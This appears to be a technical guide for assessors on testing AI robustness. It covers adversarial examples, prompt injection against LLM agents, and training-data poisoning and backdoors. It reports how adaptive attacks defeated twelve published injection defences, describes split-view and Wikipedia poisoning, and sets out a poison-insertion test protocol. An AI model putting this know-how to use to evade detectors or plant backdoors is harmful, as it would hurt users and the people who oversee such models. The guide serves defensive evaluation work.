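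In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published defences that later work showed to be ineffective. They also tried to run the code for 211 varied papers on defences and, after a few hours of effort on each, could reproduce only 46. A provider that relies on a published defence should therefore keep a working copy of the exact code it tested.

Finding such weaknesses takes less expertise than it used to. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a group of AI agents broke 37% of the real-world defences and 87% of simplified versions written as exercises. The agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models would probably do better. A provider can use the same kind of agent to attack its own defence before release.

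An assessor can detect many faulty tests without repeating them:

- A black-box attack should not do better than a white-box attack that has the same limit. If it does, the gradients are probably misleading. *Auto-ART* automates this comparison and uses a threshold of 0.15 for the gap.
- Robust accuracy should never rise when *ε* rises, because every change permitted at the lower limit is still permitted. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found auto-PGD results that broke this rule.
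- At an ℓ∞ limit of 128/255, an attacker can turn any photo into the same plain grey image, to which the model can give only one label. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy cannot then exceed 10%. A higher figure means that the attack failed to find images that certainly exist.

Passing these checks does not make a test strong, but failing one is a good reason to reject its result.

### How robust the best models are

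RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare models trained to resist small changes to their inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leaderboard's best results. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, leads in all four categories.

| Test set | Limit on changes | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
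| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The leaderboard contains no model from after 2024, so it is incomplete. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% on ImageNet under AutoAttack. That would be the highest ImageNet figure here, but it is comparable with the table only if it was measured with the same norm and limit.

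Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) put the best robust accuracy at just over 70%, and the leading model in the table is only about five points higher. If a provider claims 95% at 8/255 for a comparable task, a weak test is a more likely explanation than a breakthrough.

Some of the gains may not carry over to new images. Many leading models are trained on huge sets of synthetic images, and Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking RobustBench* that these sets contain images very similar to the test images. Training on the most similar 1% or so could give about the same robustness as training on the full set. A provider should therefore test on its own recent photos and check that nothing close to them was in the training data.

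Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. Most of these models rely on adversarial training, and Bunzel found that robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than standard models of the same design. That is about nine times the loss allowed by Raff and colleagues' formula in the earlier example, where 1% of inputs were attacks and each did no more damage than an ordinary mistake.

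Training against one kind of change often gives little protection against another. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested robust CIFAR-10 models against attackers who could alter only 20 of the 1,024 pixels. For one model trained to resist ℓ2 changes, the strongest attacks reduced robust accuracy to less than 10%. A provider that quotes a leaderboard score has to show that attackers of its service would make the same kind of change as the leaderboard tests.

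RobustBench treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. It restricts which kinds of model it ranks so that a standard attack gives reliable results, and it invites outside adaptive tests in case new defences overfit to AutoAttack. AutoAttack is therefore a sensible minimum for a standard classifier, but a service with its own detector or image filter also needs testing with an adaptive attack.

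### Certified robustness

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to an input within a stated limit will alter the label. No number of failed attacks can provide this guarantee. Randomised smoothing, a common way to obtain it, changes how the service classifies an image. The provider makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy and runs all the copies through the model. The service then returns the most common label.

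The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ* (sigma). Let *p* be the probability that the model gives a noisy copy the winning label. If *p* is more than one half, no change with an ℓ2 size below *R* can alter the winner:

*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution, gives the value below which a share *p* of standard normal values lie. For *p* = 0.9 this is about 1.28, so with *σ* = 0.5 the radius *R* is about 0.64.

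The formula works because a change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If the shift is small, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the winning label can lose only some of its votes. In the worst case, its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the example, a change of size 0.5 could reduce the probability from 90% to about 61%. A change of size 0.64 could reduce it to 50%, at which point another label could win.

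The provider can only estimate *p* from a limited number of copies, so it has to use a cautious lower bound. If the classifier assigns the label to 900 of 1,000 copies, a lower bound with 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, which reduces *R* to roughly 0.55. The certificate still has a small chance of being wrong. More noise increases *R* for a given *p*, but it also makes the photos harder to classify, which tends to lower *p*.

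A radius of 0.64 covers only very small changes to an image. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1.73 in the ℓ2 norm, so the certificate would not cover even a one-pixel sticker. Spread evenly over a photo of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of 0.64 shifts each pixel's red, green and blue values by less than half a colour level. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* also reports that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see, and that smoothing requires a lot of extra computation. An assessor should check that the provider runs the smoothed version in its live service, because the certificate does not apply to the original model.

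Another method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of outputs the model could produce for all permitted images at once. It needs no random votes, but developers usually have to train the model with this calculation in mind.

Certificates and attacks bound a model's robustness from opposite sides. If an image has a certified radius of 0.64 and an attack fools the same model with a change of 1.1, the smallest successful change lies between the two. For a whole test set, the share of images that are correctly labelled and certified up to *ε* is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. If the model with 54% accuracy under attack had 31% of the images correctly labelled and certified at the same limit, its true robust accuracy would lie between 31% and 54%. A stronger attack or a better certification method could narrow that range.

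A provider that reports 54% robust accuracy already admits that many attacks succeed, so one more successful attack does not refute the claim. But for a certified image, one counterexample within the radius contradicts the guarantee, as Jung and Szyller point out. An assessor can check for this with little effort by running a strong attack inside the certified radii of a sample of images.

### Physical and unrestricted changes

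A limit on ‖*δ*‖ poorly describes the crops, rotations and stickers available to the weapons seller in the photo-service example. Moving a photo one pixel to the left can change almost every pixel value, although a person would see the same picture.

It is better to limit the change itself, for example to rotations of up to 30 degrees. ETSI describes an attack that uses only rotation and shifting, so it has three settings, the angle and the horizontal and vertical distances. A tester could try 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts. These 775 combinations fit within the seller's budget of 1,000 queries. The test needs no gradients or scores, but it doesn't cover angles and distances between the ones tried.

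To test stickers and other physical changes, the tester has to make the object and photograph it. A printed pattern that works on screen may fail once distance, lighting or the camera changes its colours. The test plan should set the number of photos and the conditions in advance, and the tester should count failures as well as successes. Otherwise, a tester could take a hundred photos and report only the one that fooled the classifier.

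Large changes can also make the correct label unclear. If a sticker covers the entire weapon, "toy" may be a reasonable answer. People who do not know the model's output should decide whether each altered photo still shows a weapon, and the tester should exclude any photos that do not.

*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested 36 image models with random changes, masks, altered objects, common image faults and changes of style. Models trained on more data generally did better. None of these tests searches for the worst change for a particular model, so they are better evidence of how a model handles accidents, which Article 15(4) covers, than of how it handles the deliberate attacks in Article 15(5).

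## Testing language-model services with malicious inputs

### Why the classifier test does not carry over

The evasion test for the photo service relies on a limit *ε*, a correct label and an efficient search such as PGD, none of which a chatbot tester has at the start.

Text has no natural *ε* to limit how much an attacker may change an input. Adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while a completely reworded request can keep its meaning. The number of changed words therefore doesn't separate permitted inputs from forbidden ones, and an attacker can normally send any text within the input length limit. Robust accuracy has no direct equivalent for text because it requires a set of permitted changes.

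Malicious inputs are also harder to search for in text than in images. PGD can raise a colour value slightly, but a gradient attack on text has to jump to a nearby token, which may have a quite different effect from the one the gradient indicated. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, consider such attacks still unreliable for language models. One of them, GCG, uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a 20-token ending.

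Testers also have to do more work to tell whether an attack succeeded. A program can compare two labels, but someone has to judge whether a paragraph of advice is harmful. The model's answer to the same input may also change from one run to the next, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

The attacker may be someone other than the user. Another invented service, a mail assistant, reads a customer's inbox, searches their files and sends messages. An attacker could email the customer a message containing instructions for the assistant. If the assistant follows them, it might send a contract to a stranger while showing the customer a normal summary of the day's mail. The tester therefore has to check what the assistant did as well as what it wrote.

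The criteria give little guidance on how to test language-model services with malicious inputs, because AIC4 predates these services and the testing headings in prEN 18282 do not mention generative AI.

### Defining the forbidden outcomes

The tester starts by listing what the service must never do, in terms that two people would apply the same way. For the mail assistant, a usable entry would be "sends a file to an address outside the company without the customer's approval", whereas "behaves unsafely" is too vague.

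Direct misuse and prompt injection need separate lists. Nasr and colleagues note that attackers usually use jailbreaks to get content that could harm the public, such as weapon instructions, while prompt injections usually harm a particular user by stealing data, changing files or sending messages.

Testers should also report results separately for each outcome, because an average hides differences in how often attacks succeed and how much harm they could do. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tried to make an AI agent carry out five malicious tasks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports an average success rate of 57%. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another, downloading and running a malicious program, succeeded often and could give an attacker control of the user's computer. A third, which combined data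 theft with a ransom demand, succeeded less often, but a single success would do serious harm.

### Building the attack sets

The test set for direct misuse should contain requests that the provider's rules forbid and similar requests that they allow. In September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's tests, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. To test misuse of its coding agent, Anthropic used 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones, such as analysing the results of a penetration test. It ran each request ten times, because a model that refuses once may comply the next time.

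Each prompt-injection scenario pairs an ordinary task with a malicious one. For example, the customer asks for a summary of the inbox, and one email contains an instruction to forward a file. AgentDojo, a free test framework from ETH Zurich, provides such pairs in simulated office, travel, messaging and banking environments and checks whether the agent completed the malicious task. A tester of the mail assistant would adapt these scenarios to the assistant's tools and plant attacks everywhere an outsider can write, including attachments and shared documents.

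Keeping some scenarios back while developing the attacks is useful. CAISI's testers wrote attacks using a random subset of AgentDojo's office tasks, then measured success on the rest. The same attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker may not need to know exactly what the customer will ask.

### Fixed attacks, then adaptive ones

Testers should run known attacks first, because these attacks take little effort to run and, as with classifiers, allow a quick check of each new version. But the model's developers may have trained it on the same attacks or similar ones.

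CAISI tested an agent running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks on language models as a loop of four steps: propose some texts, score the results, select the most promising and update the method. In their automated search, one language model wrote eight new attacks per round after seeing the results of earlier ones, and another rated how close each came to succeeding on a scale from 1 to 10. In their reinforcement-learning attack, they also used the scores to train the model that wrote the attacks. Human red-teamers follow a similar loop by trial and error, rewriting the text after they see how the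 agent responds.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues used these methods, and in one case a gradient attack, on 12 published defences. The original evaluations had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

The table shows the seven defences tested with automated search on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. The fixed attack is a standard AgentDojo template. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

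| Defence | How it works | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks text to separate trusted from untrusted | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | 39% | 15% | 90% |
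| Model Armor | Separate detector | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 39% | 0% | 71% |

MELON and PIGuard stopped the fixed template every time, but the search got past them in most scenarios. Fixed tests were even more misleading for another model, GPT-5 Mini. The template never worked on it, even with no defence, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A provider that tested only with the template could therefore have recorded a perfect result with a useless filter.

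The other five defences did no better. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a published attack success rate of 2%, but the search reached 96%. StruQ, which also relies on training, failed in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. Of the two defences against jailbreaks, RPO let through 98% of attacks and Circuit Breakers let through 100%. Data Sentinel checks whether a detector model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspicious text. Its developers had reported that it missed almost nothing, but the attackers bypassed it in every case.

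Testers should know how the defences work. The search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacking model lacked that knowledge. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model a full description of MELON, it found injections that took effect only during the first of MELON's two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

They also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Both people and the automated search attacked 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one of these, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because it counts a success by any participant but gives the search only a single run. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. A provider that can afford only a couple of human testers should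 therefore run an automated search as well.

The test conditions favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and access to the detectors' confidence scores, which a real service might hide. But against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence, so the attackers often didn't need much computing power.

A better objection is that the 12 defences do not cover every design. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the chosen attacks would certainly fail against them. The mail assistant could use this design for "send this file to Anna", but not for "do what Anna asks in her email", where the plan depends on the untrusted text. For services with predictable tasks, fixing the plan in advance looks more promising than adding another detector, though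 detectors can still stop unskilled attackers.

### Checking the judge

If the forbidden outcome is an action, a program can usually check for it, for example by looking at the list of sent messages. Harmful text is harder to recognise, so testers often use another language model to judge it.

An adaptive attack will exploit mistakes by the judge as readily as mistakes by the service. In the test of StruQ, the attacking model could choose both the phrase the service was supposed to produce and the text around it. It learned that repeating a phrase many times made the service likely to echo it, which raised the score but revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. Even AgentDojo's programmed checks sometimes gave the wrong result, and human judges had to settle appeals in the competition.

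Reading only the reported successes won't reveal any harmful answers the judge missed. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful. The judge flags nine of them, but also flags 2% of the 990 harmless answers, or about 20. The reported success rate is then 2.9%, when the true rate is 1%. Someone who reads the 29 flagged answers will correct the false alarms but will not find the tenth harmful answer.

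A tester can measure both kinds of error by running the judge on answers that people have already labelled, including many harmful ones. These answers should come from the service being tested and include the results of adaptive attacks, because a judge that detects harmful instructions when they are stated plainly may miss the same instructions inside a story.

### Counting false refusals

A service that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so the tester must also measure how often it refuses legitimate ones. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6% of malicious requests and helped with 99.7% of permitted ones. Mythos 5.1 refused more malicious requests (90.3%) but helped with slightly fewer permitted ones (98.4%). The better choice depends on how much damage a harmful answer could do. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, that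 model refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more harmless ones.

Filters can reduce performance on ordinary tasks far more. Turning on Protect AI or PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard lowered it by only two percentage points but stopped very few adaptive attacks.

For the mail assistant, the harmless test set should include ordinary office emails that resemble injections because they contain instructions, such as "Please forward this report to the auditors before noon." A filter that blocks these emails would be useless at work, even though it would score very well in an attack test.

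### One attempt or a hundred

A low success rate per attempt can still mean that a persistent attacker will probably succeed. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections, and the success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after 100. CAISI found a similar pattern when it repeated each of its five attacks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, but 25 independent attempts at 57% would almost certainly have included a success.

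This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance per attempt in half the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker will have succeeded in about 43% of the scenarios, not the 63% calculated from the average. The tester should therefore measure success after many attempts instead of calculating it from one. The report should also state whether the attacker repeated the same text or changed it each time.

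Anthropic argues that tests with many attempts deliberately favor the attacker, because real attackers don't know the exact deployment and risk detection when they try again. This is a fair point about an attacker with one target, but Anthropic also notes that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. Even at a 0.1% success rate per attempt, that sender could expect about one success, and each customer would see at most one suspicious email.

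### Prompt-injection results from 2026

The attack success rates developers published in 2026 range from almost zero to almost 100%, depending largely on the attacker and the number of attempts. In the table, the figures for Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's system card, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's account of the February card. "Extra safeguards" means protections against prompt injection, which differ between tests.

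| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.1% | – |
| Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 1.0% | – |
| Fable 5.1, coding, older attacker | 200 | 31 of 40 scenarios | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 38 of 40 scenarios | 36 of 40 |
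| Fable 5.1, graphical interface | 200 | 2 of 14 scenarios | 2 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, browser | 10 | 10 of 110 scenarios | 0 of 110 |

The two coding tests used the same 40 scenarios, but Gray Swan had trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Without extra safeguards, the older attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5 and 9.26% on Fable 5.1. The stronger one succeeded in 90.93% on Opus 5 and 56.87% on Fable 5.1. This reversed the models' ranking, so a customer who had chosen Opus 5 for its better score against the older attacker would have been relying on that attacker's weakness.

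Updating a fixed attack set can also change the score. In July, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, on a version with more scenarios and 670 additional attacks. An assessor comparing two reports needs the version of the attack set as well as its name.

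The results also depend on which model answered. When a filter detects possible hacking or dangerous biology, Fable 5.1 hands the request to an older model. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, about 64% of requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have withstood the diverted requests, since the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. Customers are exposed to the whole service, so the figure for both models combined is the relevant one for them.

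TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated red-teamer, but on 3.77% of indirect ones. These are failure rates per attempt, so comparing them with Anthropic's rates after 15 attempts would make OpenAI's model look better than it should. The two companies also used different attacks.

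Evidence from a public competition does not depend on one developer's choice of attacker. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) describes more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They broke every model at least once, though some far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. A provider that wants to reuse attacks should therefore collect them from tests of the most robust models available.

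### What the testing guides ask for

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes several guides that testers of language models use, including a list of risks called the Top 10 for language-model applications. In *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a student project at the University of Washington, Jannawar argues that testers still lack a unified, automated way to turn this list into repeatable tests.

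OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* is closer to a test plan, with separate numbered tests for direct injection (AITG-APP-01), indirect injection (AITG-APP-02) and leaks of sensitive data (AITG-APP-03). Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, dates version 1.0 to November 2025 and says it covers the application, model, data and infrastructure. The numbers are useful in a contract because a provider that tests only what users type cannot claim to have covered indirect injection (AITG-APP-02).

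OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of a separate guide, covers threats, test strategies and tools. It leaves out conventional penetration testing because other guides already cover it. A provider that follows only this chapter would still need to check, for example, whether an ordinary software flaw lets one customer of the mail assistant open another's inbox.

A numbered test specifies which attack the tester must try, but a checklist that records only "done" or "not done" doesn't show how hard they tried. A provider could download 1,000 known injections, run each once, find that none succeeded and mark AITG-APP-02 as done. The GPT-5 Mini results show that this result might mean little. The Cloud Security Alliance's audit steps are better in this respect because they call for regular red-team exercises, but they set no minimum effort. A customer who cites any of these texts in a contract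 should also require testers to know the defences and adapt their attacks to them, and should specify how many attempts they get per scenario.

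## Testing resistance to tampered training data and models

Testers can run evasion and prompt-injection attacks on a finished model, but to test resistance to poisoning they also need access to the training pipeline. There they check the integrity controls, which are meant to prevent or reveal unauthorised changes to data and models. Separately, they let poisoned data through on purpose and measure its effect on the trained model. A provider needs both tests to judge how likely the controls are to fail and how much damage a failure could do.

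### Why a backdoored model passes accuracy tests

Say the invented photo service checks every new model on 10,000 test photos, and models usually get about 94% right. The weapons sellers have planted a backdoor that makes the model classify any weapon bearing a certain sticker as a "toy". Ordinary test photos rarely show that sticker. Even if two of the 10,000 do, accuracy falls by at most 0.02 percentage points, while chance alone can shift the result by about half a point either way.

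*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a contractor to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has kept back, which shows how it handles typical applicants but not rare inputs. A dishonest contractor could therefore build in a backdoor and charge applicants for a tiny change to their details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

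A larger test set of the same kind would not help the bank. Poisoning that makes a model worse on ordinary inputs is easier to find if testers measure accuracy for each class separately. If 100 of the 10,000 test photos show weapons, and the model's accuracy on them falls from 90% to 50%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.4 percentage points. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) suggests per-class measurement for this reason. ETSI considers such poisoning easy to detect when inputs are stable and the provider rarely updates the model, but the photo service retrains every week on new uploads.

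That ETSI report uses "poisoning" only for attacks that degrade a model and treats backdoors as a separate class. An assessor who reads "tested for poisoning" in a provider's report should therefore ask whether the tests included a backdoor trigger.

### Checking the integrity controls

The assessor first finds out who can change the training images, labels, code and model files, and whether those people need that access. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by staff of BSI, testing companies and research institutes, recommends screening developers and restricting access to data storage and development machines, partly because backdoors are hard to detect after training.

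Hashes show whether a file has changed. Provenance records show where each file came from, and EN 304 223 requires them in a basic form for public data. A change log shows who altered what, and when. In September 2025 NIST presented a project to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, including controls for model integrity and data provenance.

All these records can exist without anyone looking at them. To find out, a tester makes a few unauthorised changes and waits. The tester needs written permission and a way to undo each change, and the staff who should notice must not know the date. For the photo service, the trial could include these changes:

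| Change made by the tester | Control that should reveal it | Why it might go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel 20 stored weapon photos as "toy" | Hashes | The hashes cover the images but not the labels |
| Replace 20 images in the licensed collection, using a developer's account | Change log | The same account can edit the log |
| Swap the downloaded starting model for another file | Hash check before training | The check ran only on the day of the download |
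| Upload 20 mislabelled photos as an ordinary seller | Upload filters | The provider computes hashes after the upload, so they match |

The tester records whether anyone noticed the altered data, how long that took, and whether the next retraining was stopped. If staff take ten days to notice, the provider has already trained at least one model on the altered data. Integrity controls don't catch the case in the last row, because the seller used the upload page as intended and there was no break-in to detect.

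### How hashes came to protect web data

Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get poisoned data into a large dataset. They studied ten datasets of links to images, each with a fixed caption or label. Everyone who used such a dataset downloaded the images again from the links.

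Some of the links led to expired domains that anyone could buy. In August 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For LAION-400M, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%, or about 40,000 images. Buyers could not alter the captions, but they could choose domains whose images had captions that already suited their purpose. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the people who later download the images see different content.

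They also described an attack on Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but many developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which are made by copying articles in a known order. An attacker could predict to the minute when an article would be copied and edit it just before. The snapshot would keep the edit even after a volunteer had removed it from the live page. To prevent this, Wikipedia could randomise the order or hold back recent edits until moderators have had time to revert any vandalism.

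Hashes prevent split-view poisoning because a replaced image no longer matches the hash in the list. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. However, a strict check also rejects harmless images that a website has resized or recompressed, so an old dataset gradually shrinks. At the time, the team knew of no real attack on a dataset of this size. Their domain prices date from 2022, so a provider should look up the expired domains in its own list instead of quoting these prices.

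### What random inspection finds

Many providers have staff inspect a random sample of the training data. Suppose 100 of the photo service's 1,000,000 training images are poisoned and staff inspect 1,000. Each inspected image has a 99.99% chance of being clean, so the chance of seeing at least one poisoned image is about 1 − 0.9999^1000, or 9.5%. To raise that chance to 95%, staff would have to inspect about 29,500 images, which would take 82 hours at ten seconds each.

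With the same effort, staff are much more likely to find poisoned images if they inspect only those that an attacker can reach. If all 100 poisoned images are among the 20,000 that users supplied, a sample of 1,000 from that group will contain about five of them on average, and at least one 99.4% of the time. This sampling would not detect tampering in the licensed collection, so the provider still needs hashes there.

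Both calculations assume that staff recognise a poisoned image when they see it. A photo of a pistol labelled "toy" is easy to spot. Berghoff and colleagues mention subtler attacks in which every label looks plausible, and even inspecting every image could fail to catch those.

### Inserting poison on purpose

The poison-insertion test measures what happens when these controls fail:

1. Copy the data, filters and training code to a separate environment from which no model can reach the live service.
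2. Photograph weapons with a chosen sticker and label the photos "toy". Keep a list of them, and set aside other weapon photos with the same sticker for step 5.
3. Insert 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 of the marked photos through a copy of the upload page, so that they pass every filter a seller's photos would pass.
4. Retrain once for each number, and preferably several times, because training involves chance.
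5. For each model, record the clean accuracy (the accuracy on ordinary photos) and the attack success rate on the photos set aside in step 2. Also record how many inserted photos the filters removed and whether an alarm reached a person.

The run without poisoned data is necessary because a sticker can confuse a clean model too. Testing photos with a different sticker is also useful. If they also fool the poisoned model, it has learned to respond to stickers in general, and someone could more easily discover the attack by accident.

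The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Photos inserted | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Removed by filters | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0% | 2% | – | No |
| 10 | 94.1% | 2% | 0 | No |
| 100 | 93.9% | 61% | 8 | No |
| 1,000 | 94.0% | 98% | 730 | Yes |

The sellers in the threat model can insert at most 200 photos, and 100 were enough to create a usable backdoor without raising an alarm. A provider that tested only with 1,000 photos would miss this and could report that its alarm works. Even in the last row, the 270 photos that got past the filters were enough to create the backdoor, so the alarm is useful only if somebody halts the retraining. The provider would next try 20 and 50 photos to find out how many the attack needs. Clean accuracy barely changes in any row, so it cannot serve as the acceptance criterion for this test.

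As with evasion, testers should know the defences. If the filter looks for many similar photos from one account, they should spread the photos over several accounts and vary the background. They should also try at least one attack that leaves the labels correct, since mislabelled photos of weapons are the easiest poisoned data to filter out.

### Whether larger models need more poison

A common argument against testing is that attackers control too small a share of the training data. Researchers encouraged this argument by reporting their results as percentages of the data. If an attacker had to tamper with 0.1% of a large language model's training data, the attack would take an enormous amount of text, and larger models would require more.

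Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained every combination three times, which made 72 models.

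Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

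With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. First, they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The poisoned model still did about as well on standard benchmarks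 as one fine-tuned without poison, so those benchmarks would not have exposed the attack.

The experiments cover only simple backdoors, and training an agent to steal files under particular conditions might take more poisoned examples. The largest model was small by the standards of 2026. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives later safety training. In the German-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

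The figure of 250 applies to attacks that make language models output gibberish, so the photo service cannot adopt it as a limit, but the practice of counting poisoned examples still applies. If users supply only 2% of the training data, that can still be 20,000 photos, so the percentage alone does not show that the service is safe. An acceptance criterion should name a number, for example that with 200 poisoned photos inserted, the attack success rate is no more than three percentage points above that of the clean model.

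### A guarantee from separate training sets

An insertion test covers only the poisoned data that the tester made. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee that covers any poisoned images, up to a certain number. The provider hashes each training image together with its label, uses the hash to assign the image to one of *k* groups, and trains a separate classifier on each group. When a photo arrives, all *k* classifiers vote and the service returns the most common label.

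A poisoned image lands in only one group, so it can corrupt only one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. If the winning label has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up has *n*₂, the answer survives any *r* insertions or deletions for which

2*r* < *n*₁ − *n*₂

Suppose 100 classifiers, each trained on a separate group of images, vote on a photo, with 70 for "weapon", 25 for "toy" and five for other labels. "Weapon" leads by 45 votes, so 22 poisoned images cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered image may be assigned to a different group.

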